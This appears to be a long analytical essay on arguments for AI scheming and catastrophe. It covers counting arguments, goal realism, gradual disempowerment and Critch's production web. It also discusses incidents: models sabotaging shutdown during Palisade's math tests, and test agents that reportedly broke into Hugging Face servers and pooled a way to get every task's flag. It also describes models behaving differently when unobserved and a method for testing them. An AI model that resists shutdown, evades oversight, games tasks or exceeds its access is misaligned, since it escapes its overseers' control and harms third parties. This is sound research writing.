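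Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the researchers used 992 problems for training. The number of functions that get all 992 right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

which is a number more than 430 million digits long. A function picked at random from this set would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but the real networks generalized to problems they had not seen.

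This isn't because networks can't overfit. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but no better than chance on new examples. The weights of these networks were usually quite close to those of normally trained networks, one of which got 98.5% of new examples right.

The parallel with overfitting is a strong objection to the strict counting argument, since it shows that we can't predict the result of training just by counting the networks that fit the data. But success on new examples is weaker evidence against scheming than against overfitting, because a schemer would also do well on them unless they gave it a real chance to gain power.

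Carlsmith argued in his reply to the essay that even if training favors networks that behave similarly on familiar and unfamiliar data, a schemer meets this standard because it pursues the same goal throughout. That is true if we describe the schemer by its goal, but not if we describe it by its actions, which change dramatically when it sees an opportunity. Belrose and Pope think that networks are biased against functions whose outputs change a lot in response to subtle cues. A goal reductionist has no reason to prefer Carlsmith's description unless it is better at predicting what training produces.

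Carlsmith also accepts that the hazy argument would once have led him to take overfitting seriously. He thinks this would have been reasonable before anyone had evidence about how networks learn. In his view, we need evidence that training disfavors schemers in particular, which the evidence about overfitting doesn't provide by itself.

### How to divide the possibilities

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. It works for dice because people design dice to land on each side equally often. If we applied it to all the ways a die could be tilted when it stops, we would expect dice to stop balanced on their corners, which almost never happens. We could also use it to give any event a probability of 50%, since the event either happens or doesn't.

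*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle. The puzzle asks for the probability that the part of the line inside the circle is longer than a side of the triangle. This depends on what we choose at random:

| What we choose at random | Probability that the line is longer |
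|---|---|
| The two points where it meets the circle | 1/3 |
| The distance of its midpoint from the center | 1/2 |
| The position of its midpoint within the circle | 1/4 |

The last two answers differ because the line is longer whenever its midpoint is less than half a radius from the center. That is half of the possible distances but only a quarter of the circle's area.

Applying the principle to scheming raises the same difficulty. If the possibilities are "schemer" and "not a schemer", scheming gets a probability of 50%. If they are the four kinds of model in the gold coin example, it gets 25%, although Carlsmith did not reach his own estimate this way. If we count every long-term goal separately, the probability is close to 100%. The count of outcomes in Pac-Man had the same problem.

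*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* is less dismissive of counting arguments than Belrose and Pope are. It accepts that counting gives some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train the systems. In the comments, one reader objected that friendly goals would be rare however we described the possibilities. The author called this a counting argument about counting arguments. The author guessed that, of all possible sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs many times. Counting the possibilities doesn't show what matters, which is how hard it is to set up a process that selects for the trait.

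A better count would use the network's weights, because training changes the weights directly. Evan Hubinger and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth defended corrected counting arguments in comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. In one such correction, many settings of the weights can produce the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings. Suppose a toy network has ten weights, each either 0 or 1. If a simple function requires particular values for three of them, the other seven can have any values, so 2⁷ = 128 settings produce it. If a complicated function requires particular values for eight, only 2² = 4 settings produce it. A random setting is therefore 32 times as likely to produce the simple function. This way of counting correctly predicts that networks will often learn simple patterns and generalize.

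It is less clear what a preference for simplicity predicts about goals. One commenter argued that it still favors arbitrary goals, because an instruction to use whatever random data is in memory as the goal is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Another asked what counting possible goals adds once they are weighted by simplicity. Carlsmith doubts that simplicity helps schemers much. He estimates that a model with a trillion parameters needs at most about a millionth of its capacity to represent a concept such as honesty. Any capable model will need such concepts anyway to understand the world, so being motivated by them may take very little extra capacity. A schemer also has to work out that good performance serves its goal and keep looking for a chance to act. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

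### Goal realism and goal reductionism

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposes choosing between the different counts by applying the principle of indifference only to variables that explain the others. If a system's goal explains its behavior, we may count goals but not behaviors. This would permit the counting argument for scheming and rule out the one for overfitting.

Belrose and Pope reply that goals don't explain behavior in this way. They reject goal realism and defend a version of goal reductionism on which an AI system just learns many habits that different situations trigger. Belrose later said this part of the essay was a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of the indifference principle. The overfitting parallel doesn't depend on goal reductionism, so a goal realist could reject the counting argument too. Belrose also said that they had not meant to deny that goals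 will describe some AI systems well.

One of their arguments for reductionism is that a system's goal can't change unless its behavior would also change in some possible situation. They take this as a sign that behavior is more fundamental. But a die also can't become loaded without changing how it would land on some possible throw, and the weight inside it still explains how it lands. Goals could likewise depend on behavior in this sense and still cause it.

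They also argue that training is unlikely to produce a separate "goal slot", a part of the system whose contents could be swapped while everything else stayed the same. A system ready to pursue any goal has to keep a great deal of information that its current goal doesn't require. Engineers also generally get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from reusable parts. Wentworth answered that evolution shaped whole organisms and still produced separate organs. Carlsmith objected that explicit goals clearly help explain some human behavior. If he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, he represents the trip and how the ticket makes it possible.

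Belrose and Pope think goal realism leads to absurd conclusions, and their example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument against natural selection. A frog that aims at small black dots will catch just as many flies as one that aims at flies, if most such dots in the air are flies. Fodor argued that natural selection therefore can't favor one aim over the other, and concluded that something was wrong with the theory. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, think the mistake was to assume that the frog has one exact aim. Evolution only had to produce frogs that did the right thing in the situations they were likely to meet. Belrose and Pope say that training has the same task, which is much easier than instilling one exact aim, and that a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet has the right aim in every sense that matters.

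This is a good answer to Fodor, but it is less reassuring about AI. If someone threw black pellets past a frog, the frog would either snap at them or not, and we could find out which without deciding what it was really aiming at. But the frog's ancestors may never have met a pellet, so we couldn't infer from their survival what the frog would do. An advanced AI system may similarly get a chance to take power that had no counterpart in training. The claim that the system "behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet" would cover that chance, but training could not have tested how the system would respond to it.

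Belrose and Pope also claim that reductionism makes goals easy to predict, because systems learn to imitate patterns in their training data, including ones that look like pursuing a goal. Which patterns will dominate in unfamiliar situations is an open question, as they acknowledge, and it was the difficulty in predicting what the CoinRun agent would do.

### Objectives inside the system

Researchers could also look for goals in a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which Belrose and Pope quote, takes this approach. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". By this definition, a thermostat is not an optimizer because it doesn't compare possibilities. If two observers disagreed about whether a system was an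 optimizer, they could try to settle this by looking inside it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a looser definition, which says that a system plans toward internally represented goals if it consistently chooses behavior by predicting whether that behavior will lead to favored outcomes. The clearest example is PlaNet, a program that generates many sequences of actions, predicts the results of each, and adds up the rewards it expects along the way. A single network might do something similar without separate parts for predicting and scoring. How far existing networks of this kind do so is an important open question, according to the paper.

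Finding a system's internal objective, however, might not tell us how it will behave. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its internal objective is to minimize lawsuits. But if N is small, its choices mostly reflect the language model, which generates the sort of plans that surgeons write. If N is huge, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into canceling surgery, because blackmail isn't among the features of safe plans that the classifier learned from past cases.

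The example shows that we can't infer a system's behavior from a label on one of its parts. It is weaker evidence that internal search is harmless, because the classifier scores plans by their resemblance to old ones, whereas PlaNet scores them by their predicted outcomes. If a hospital planner accurately predicted the consequences of blackmail, it might rate blackmail as a very good way to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope argue that real internal optimizers would work like their planner in the relevant respects, but whether they would depends on what the scoring part has learned.

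Wentworth thinks a sound version of the counting argument would be about *general-purpose search*, the ability to take in a problem from some broad class and solve it. People often solve a large new problem by breaking it into smaller ones and solving those in the same way. A single procedure for all these problems may be more compact than a separate habit for each, so if training favors compact solutions, it may favor search. He concedes that nobody understands search well enough to make this argument rigorous. He also doubts that search would be the compact solution in current kinds of network, and expects most of the risk to come from other kinds.

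Belrose replied that internal search is almost always benign, and that a system could acquire resources without internal search. Wentworth agreed with the second point. If they are right, a system might be dangerous without being an optimizer, so the structural definition can't replace facts about behavior in a risk argument.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith also replied that Belrose and Pope had left out two of his arguments, which are about the path that training takes rather than the number of possible results. In one, training happens to give a model a long-term goal that goes along with good performance, and this goal leads the model to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, the model already understands its situation but has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. The smallest change that would improve its performance may be to give it some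 long-term goal, because almost any such goal would make it perform well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith says that these arguments also depend partly on the variety of schemer-like goals, but that they rely on causal claims we could investigate as well.

The second path works best if training can replace a model's goal while leaving its abilities alone. Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, doubts that real systems separate goals from abilities so neatly. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has a goal and a separate mechanism for pursuing it. In a *messy* one, the pursuit of goals comes from a mix of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills. People are somewhere in between, since they can work out how to do an unfamiliar task but also take cookies from a jar without having decided to.

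Messiness makes scheming harder in two ways. Turning a messy system into a schemer might require changing many of its habits, not just making one small change to its goal. A messy schemer might also be worse at its job. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal rights advocate who plans to donate the wages to animal charities and a man who loves the work. The advocate may try just as hard but will probably do worse, because horror would get in the way.

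He also thinks that scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than other behavior does. An assistant could give helpful answers largely out of trained habit, but a schemer's habits have to depend on a calculation that being helpful leads to power, and it must be ready to drop them when the calculation changes. Calling a model a schemer therefore assumes much more about what goes on inside it than saying only that it reliably earns high reward in training.

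The distinction therefore makes goal realism a matter of degree. The cleaner a system is, the more a statement about its goal describes a part that engineers could find and change. Carlsmith doesn't think messiness makes systems safe, since people are fairly messy and still seek power. But messiness means that doubts about goals weaken the case for scheming more than the case for misalignment in general.

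### Scheming as a disposition

We could try to define scheming without mentioning a true goal. On the simplest version, a system is a schemer if it acts well when people are observing it and badly when they aren't. Since a system can respond only to what it can detect, the difference to measure is:

P(harmful act | it detects no oversight) − P(harmful act | it detects oversight)

Both probabilities are conditional on the system having an opportunity to do harm. They are facts about the system's policy, so they are the same whichever goal we ascribe to it. Someone must still specify what counts as harm and what counts as oversight.

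This definition covers systems that hardly anyone would call schemers. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and evolve, came to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stopped the unwanted behavior during the evaluation, and resumed it afterward. Selection can explain this without supposing that any of the programs planned for the future, since those that behaved this way survived the tests. A reward seeker that cares about nothing beyond the current task might also cheat only when nobody could catch it.

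Carlsmith worries more about schemers than about reward seekers because schemers have a reason to hide their motives in every test, and perhaps to sabotage research on keeping later systems under control. We could add these dispositions to the definition, along with waiting for a better opportunity and helping other AI systems gain power. But the list would keep growing, and it wouldn't explain why the items should occur together. The claim that a model wants power for some long-term purpose predicts all of them, so without it we would need separate evidence for each.

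Some important calculations require only a model's disposition, without assigning it a goal. Suppose that a model does something harmful in 30% of its opportunities when it detects no oversight, and never when it does detect oversight. If it fails to detect oversight in 10% of tests, each test has a 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 chance of exposing it. The chance that 100 independent tests expose it is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it fails to detect oversight in only one test in a thousand, the chance falls to about 3%. More convincing tests would improve the odds, whatever goal the testers attribute to the model.

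### Looking for hidden goals

Haroen, Lorkowski and Nellessen (2026), in *Propensities Please*, try to do this by fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents to convince it that no effective oversight exists. This belief gives the model an incentive to pursue any misaligned preferences it has been hiding. The method doesn't require a realistic test scenario, readable reasoning or any interference with the network's internal activity.

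If a model starts to misbehave after being fine-tuned on documents that say nobody can stop it, testers have learned something about what it would do if it believed that. They may still not know which goal it has, because a schemer and a reward seeker could both take advantage of missing oversight. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so testers would need to check that the documents hadn't taught it to misbehave. Good behavior would be reassuring only if the model had come to believe the documents.

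It is also hard to tell whether a model distinguishes tests from real use. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), written by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that the most advanced models are "not that eval aware" and that people mistake other behavior for a consistent awareness of being tested. This is one tester's judgment, but the distinction between awareness and paranoia matters for the dispositional definition. If a model suspects a test everywhere, including in real use, its suspicion doesn't help it behave differently when nobody is watching. For that, it would have to be suspicious more often in tests than in real use.

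Looking inside the model could in principle avoid this problem, but researchers would have to decide what to look for. Thorstad, citing work from 2025, argues that current systems remain hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues probed a model for a goal they had given it, and Rajcic and Søgaard did not test for hidden plans, so neither experiment shows whether researchers could find a goal that nobody had specified and that the model was concealing.

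Scheming would also be harder to probe for in a messy model, because there might be no single part that corresponds to the model's true goal. A probe could still be useful if it found internal activity that reliably preceded harmful acts when the model detected no oversight. Researchers could check the probe's predictions against the model's behavior even if they disagreed about its goal.

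## Risk arguments that name no agent or redraw its boundary

The case for scheming assumes a lot about what an AI system wants. Other arguments for catastrophe ascribe no goals to any AI system. They describe faulty software doing damage that nobody intended, or companies and governments that serve people less and less as they automate. If these arguments are sound, someone who thinks every goal ascription is observer-relative could still have good reason to expect a catastrophe. But the arguments rely heavily on words such as "incentive" and "pressure", which may implicitly ascribe goals.

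### Knight Capital's order router

The trading firm Knight Capital's loss in 2012, which Bensinger used against Searle, is a clear case of large damage without a goal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the loss, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to a program called a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest the old code.

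In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. When orders with this setting arrived on August 1, the eighth server ran the old code, which kept sending out orders because it received no signal to stop.

Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million, compared with the $440 million that Bensinger reported.

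Ascribing a goal to the router doesn't help explain this. If it had been trying to complete its customers' orders, it would have stopped when they were complete. Saying that it was trying to trade as much as possible adds nothing to the fact that the counter was missing, and engineers can also use that fact to work out what to repair.

The case is an incomplete model of catastrophe because the router did not resist being stopped. If the staff had disconnected it, it would not have regained access to the market another way. But Knight had no procedure for halting the router, so it stayed connected while the staff looked for the fault. The SEC noted that Knight's systems had sent employees 97 e-mails mentioning an error before the market opened, and that the firm did not act on them. One attempted repair made things worse because the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were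 working correctly, and those servers began running the old code too. The staff had spread the fault themselves, though someone who saw only the trades might have thought that the router was resisting them.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy et al., 2025) defines agency in a way that makes this difference explicit. A system has *functional agency* if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. The paper excludes thermostats because they can't adapt, and Knight's router would be excluded for the same reason. The damage the router caused was also limited. Knight lost money, but some other traders got better prices as a result. To threaten human control permanently, a fault would have to continue despite people's efforts to stop it, or do irreversible damage before they could stop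 it.

### Processes that don't depend on any one agent

Competition between companies might continue in this way even if no single company or machine resisted being stopped. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) defines a *robust agent-agnostic process* as one that tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front choose the route, but who is at the front may change. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than just one person.

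Critch's main example of a dangerous process is a story called the production web. In it, technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions, and the software soon does most of the managing. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they need nothing from companies run by people.

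The companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to show in court that they are doing any harm. By the time people agree that the companies are a threat, they are too dependent on the companies to stop them. The companies then use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need to live and machines do not.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs or decline. The outcome is the same each time. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the concept, explains that "agent-agnostic" refers to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain more than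 the particular agents who fill them. To predict the outcome, we should ask whether the market has monopolies, unions or effective regulators, not just what one firm will do.

This process has the robustness that Knight's router lacked. If a government shut down one automated company, its competitors would take over its customers. Critch describes competition as a control loop that keeps the world on course toward faster production. He writes that the pressure doesn't "care" which jobs go first, but he puts the word in quotation marks and warns against treating the process as an agent.

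### Institutions that no longer need workers

Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process in 2025 they called *gradual disempowerment*. Governments and companies now have to give some weight to what people want, partly because they need people's work. If AI systems can do the work more cheaply, that reason disappears.

Suppose, for example, that serving its citizens well costs a government 20% of its revenue. If it neglects them, they strike, emigrate or work less, and it loses half of the revenue that comes from their work. Neglect then costs more than it saves only if their work provides more than 40% of the government's revenue. At 70%, the government would lose 35% of its revenue in order to save 20%. At 10%, it would lose only 5%, so neglect would save it money.

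People can have influence without working. Pensioners, for example, vote, and governments look after them. The argument therefore also has to show that votes and protests would lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would give states much more influence over culture and behavior, and that this could make it harder for citizens to organize. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarizes how they expect the losses to combine: people lose their place in economic decisions, a flood of AI-generated content changes the culture, and a state run by AI becomes effective but has no means of democratic participation.

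Every AI system in this account could do exactly what its user asks, such as making a company's accounting cheaper or a ministry's decisions faster. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. In its main example, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford what they need to survive.

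Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account, which Jedlička also discusses, relies less on the loss of work. Kasirzadeh expects many smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, to weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse. This argument doesn't depend on AI having goals either, because a weakened society can collapse under an ordinary shock even if no system aimed at that result.

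### Whether goals come back under other names

Many of the goals in these arguments are people's goals. Critch's walkers keep heading for the restaurant because they want to eat there. Managers buy the software in the production web because they want higher profits. Incentives also presuppose goals, since an incentive is a reason for someone who wants something, but Searle would accept that managers and politicians really have goals. In the early stages, then, the arguments require only human goals and AI systems that do useful work.

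"Selection pressure" need not refer to anyone's goal. Suppose that two groups of companies each start with half of an economy. One group reinvests all its returns and grows by 10% a year. The other is equally productive but spends part of its returns on things people need, so it grows more slowly:

| Share of returns spent on people | Growth per year | Group's share of the economy after 100 years |
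|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 1% |

The shares follow from the growth rates, whatever goals the companies or their software have. The table also shows that the argument is weaker if looking after people costs little, because the shares of companies that do it then shrink very slowly, and a modest tax on the others could make up the difference. Critics of the production web have argued that the cost would be small, because a highly automated economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its output.

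Critch's story refers to goals more clearly near the end. He writes that the companies' objectives could "loosely be described" as maximizing production, but that their true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters. A goal reductionist could accept this as a statement about how the companies are disposed to act. But Critch also says the companies have been optimizing for objectives misaligned with human survival, and the story needs a claim like this. While people are the customers and owners, a company has to please them to grow. Once people have lost those roles, we need another reason to expect the companies to keep expanding instead of giving people food and water.

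Some critics think ordinary misalignment is the only plausible reason automated companies would let people die of thirst, since a company that did what its shareholders wanted would not let that happen to them. A defender of Critch can reply that people could lose control through instructions that the systems obey. Suppose each board tells its automated chief executive to check with it less often, because rival companies are moving faster. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but a company that did so alone would fall behind. This explains how people could stop supervising the companies without any system disobeying, but not why the systems would ignore people who later asked for water.

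The argument lacks a premise about the systems' dispositions. We need evidence of what they would do if people asked for water that a factory also needed, whether or not we call that disposition a goal.

A faster version of the production web depends even more on planning. In it, automated organizations trading in a digital currency publish leaks that weaken other companies' bargaining positions, give homeowners cars and yachts so they won't support regulation, and send armed drones to pressure heads of state. This is power-seeking by systems that foresee opposition and act to overcome it. Market competition might explain why such systems spread, but predicting what they would do again relies on instrumental convergence.

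The gradual disempowerment argument has a similar gap in its claim that the loss would be permanent. Jedlička points out that Kulveit and colleagues expect security forces equipped with AI to prevent a revolution. If those forces obey a small group of rulers, the goals behind the disempowerment are the rulers'. If they obey nobody, the argument needs a claim about how AI systems would respond to people who tried to regain control. A third possibility is that people can't switch the systems off because they depend on them for food and power. This version depends least on goals, since it doesn't require the machines to resist.

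### The model and the program around it

One can also keep the agent in a risk argument but change what counts as part of it. Many AI agents consist of a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. Suppose a company wants such an agent to restore its website. The program stores this target as text. In each cycle, it sends the model the target and the latest results, receives the next command, runs it, and checks whether the website is working. If it isn't, the program starts another cycle.

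If we draw the agent's boundary around the model alone, we may find only a tool, as Christiano argued against Soares. But the model and the program together keep returning to the target. Miehling and colleagues argue more generally that agency can emerge in a system from interactions among simpler agents, people and the environment.

The pursuit may sometimes come from the model rather than the program. For example, a model might tend to suggest commands that give it more access to the company's computers, whatever target it receives. Engineers could test for this by running the same model in several programs and several models in the same program, without having to decide which part is the real agent. If the tendency followed the model from one program to another, retraining the model would be a sensible response.

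As with the overheating motor, moving the boundary doesn't change the chance of harm. Suppose one way to fix the website is to break into another company's server. The program runs for ten cycles and executes every command the model suggests, and in each cycle the model has a 0.3 chance of suggesting the break-in. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, wherever we draw the boundary.

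The choice still matters in practice because it affects where people look for ways to reduce the risk:

| Change | Part changed | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97% |
| Train the model to suggest break-ins a tenth as often | Model | 26% |
| Block nine in ten break-in commands | Program | 26% |
| Stop after two cycles | Program | 51% |
| Train the model and stop after two cycles | Both | 6% |

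Training the model and blocking commands are equally effective here, but the training would also help in every other program that used this model, including ones the developer had never seen. The block would protect only this program, though it would keep working if the company switched to a worse model. The boundary also affects what people test. Someone who gave the model a single prompt would measure a 30% chance that it suggests a break-in and could miss the 97% chance that the whole arrangement would carry one out. Miehling and colleagues think the field underestimates both what agents can do and how risky they are because it focuses on individual models.

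Critch mentions that we could draw the boundary more widely still and call a process such as the production web an agent, with a boundary that cuts across those of the companies in it, though he expects this to confuse more than it helps. He suggests looking both at the companies and their systems and at the market, because the remedies differ. We might try to give each company and system a strong preference against harming people, and to reduce the market competition that rewards companies for removing people from decisions. He thinks both remedies are valuable and probably necessary.

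### Whether these risks are easier to correct

One objection is that risk arguments that don't rely on AI goals support a different, less frightening conclusion. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why people couldn't respond to the problems as they emerge, whereas it may be too late to act once an AI takeover becomes apparent. The post also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since well-aligned systems might be less selfish and more competent than people and could increase our effective control.

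Jedlička objects that the gradual accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and organize against it, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička also cites the Writers Guild of America, whose members demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Countries may also follow different paths. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses better than the United States can, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of power less likely.

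These points count strongly against treating gradual disempowerment as the default. They also show that the argument for it can't simply replace Carlsmith's. Its conclusion that humans lose power doesn't depend on his premises about misaligned objectives, so the argument gives no support to his claim that AI systems will seek power. Someone who accepted only the gradual argument should worry about wages, voting and dependence on machines, but would have little reason to expect a sudden takeover.

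But some arguments without AI goals describe fast disasters. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each sets its system to retaliate with everything it has. One system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the final decision, but they have orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack, and the result is the same. Like Knight's router, the faulty system doesn't adapt to being stopped, but it is still deadly because nobody has time to stop it. Critch agrees that a slower war would leave more chances for someone to make peace.

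Slow problems can also become harder to correct, so a long warning helps only if people keep enough power to act on it. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of passing a reform that would protect them. If the chance stays at 10%, they will almost certainly succeed within 50 years. If it halves every ten years because they are losing influence, the chance that they never succeed is about 22%. If it halves every five years, the chance that they never succeed is about 45%.

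Historical cases support both sides. Jedlička's discussion of railways shows how hard it can be to reverse a choice once others have built around it. Britain set a standard track width by law in 1846, and such standards tend to last because changing them is expensive and everyone has to change together. Resistance to new machines has sometimes won concessions, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites' revolt and the later attacks on threshing machines were often short-lived. The Luddites' employers still needed workers and film studios still needed writers, whereas gradual disempowerment concerns what would happen if employers no longer needed people.

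## Incidents in which the behavior was agreed and the goal disputed

The missing counter explained everything Knight Capital's router did, so nobody asked what its goal was. People do ask about the goals of language models that interfere with a shutdown or break into a company's servers. In the shutdown tests of 2025 and two sets of break-ins in 2026, investigators largely agreed about what the models did but gave different accounts of why.

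### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that several language models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown to finish a task. Each model worked through a series of math problems, using a command to request the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would shut the model down. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and described this as "a dangerous capacity for self-preservation".

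Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* proposes a simpler explanation. The user had told the model to solve the problems and submit its answers, and a model that obeyed the shutdown could never submit them. DeepMind's researchers built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions:

| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini obeyed at once |
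|---|---|
| The instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| The instructions say that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
| The instructions say that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model also learns that a newer model will replace it and that it will be wiped | 100% |
| The original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

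In the last three versions, o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs.

The 7% in the top row is the share of runs in which Gemini immediately requested the next problem. DeepMind counted anything else as a failure to comply, including attempts to save results or submit answers early, so the other 93% is not a sabotage rate. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The rate therefore depends on what someone counts as resistance, but not on which goal they ascribe to the model.

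Wanting to survive and wanting to finish the math would both explain the resistance in the first two versions, but they predict different results in the others. A model that wanted to survive should have resisted most when it learned that it would be wiped, and should still have resisted after submitting its answers. Gemini did neither. Moving the shutdown to the end of the test separated the two explanations, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. Gemini's written reasoning also fitted wanting to finish the math, since whenever it failed to comply in the second version, it had written that it needed to complete its task or save its progress.

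DeepMind concludes that the test gives little evidence of a survival drive, but allows that models may have a mild preference for survival. Even 1,000 runs without a failure can't exclude rare resistance, because if Gemini failed to obey in 0.3% of such runs, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The wording of the instructions also affects the result. Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. In DeepMind's test, Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's.

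Gemini may also have treated the shutdown as part of a puzzle. In 89% of its failures in the second version, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early and the player assumes there must be a way around it. A commenter was less forgiving, arguing that if someone tells you that another person may try to take your pen during a math quiz, and that you should let them, you don't usually hide the pen.

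Another commenter thought DeepMind had missed what made the tests interesting. A model that resists shutdown so that it can finish its math problems is following the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, even if it places no value on survival. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow kind of instrumental convergence, where shutdown would interfere with the model's current task, from a general kind, where training has made the model preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind explained everything in the tests. The commenter answered that the narrow kind was dangerous enough. Even if a model gets a new goal in every conversation, shutdown will interfere with most of those goals, so the model can work out each time that it should avoid shutdown.

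If the commenter is right, the argument from power-seeking doesn't require a goal that lasts across conversations. The two then disagreed about how well people can control the goal within a conversation. The researcher would be much less worried if one sentence prioritizing shutdown reliably worked. The commenter expected each such sentence to fix only one behavior, and doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have stopped the resistance. The researcher agreed that it wouldn't have, because the situation was too strange for the model to infer the user's intent.

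These tests did no damage, but if someone had connected a real off switch in the same way, Gemini would have failed to obey at once in 16% of runs with the simple warning, whether its goal was to survive or to finish its math. The explanation matters more for predicting when a model will resist. A survival drive could cause resistance in any shutdown, while a drive to finish tasks should cause it only when the shutdown would interrupt a task. Fixing a survival drive would probably require retraining, but a clearer prompt might be enough to fix a conflict between instructions. DeepMind describes the conflict as a risk of accidents rather than misalignment, which puts more of the blame on whoever wrote the prompt. The developer is still partly responsible, since training also shapes how a model handles conflicting instructions.

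Neither explanation is enough to predict a catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will resist when this would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

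### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and copied private data. OpenAI then allowed two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research to spend six days studying the agents' records. The researchers published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

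The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them ended up using this channel as a message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that within four hours the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task.

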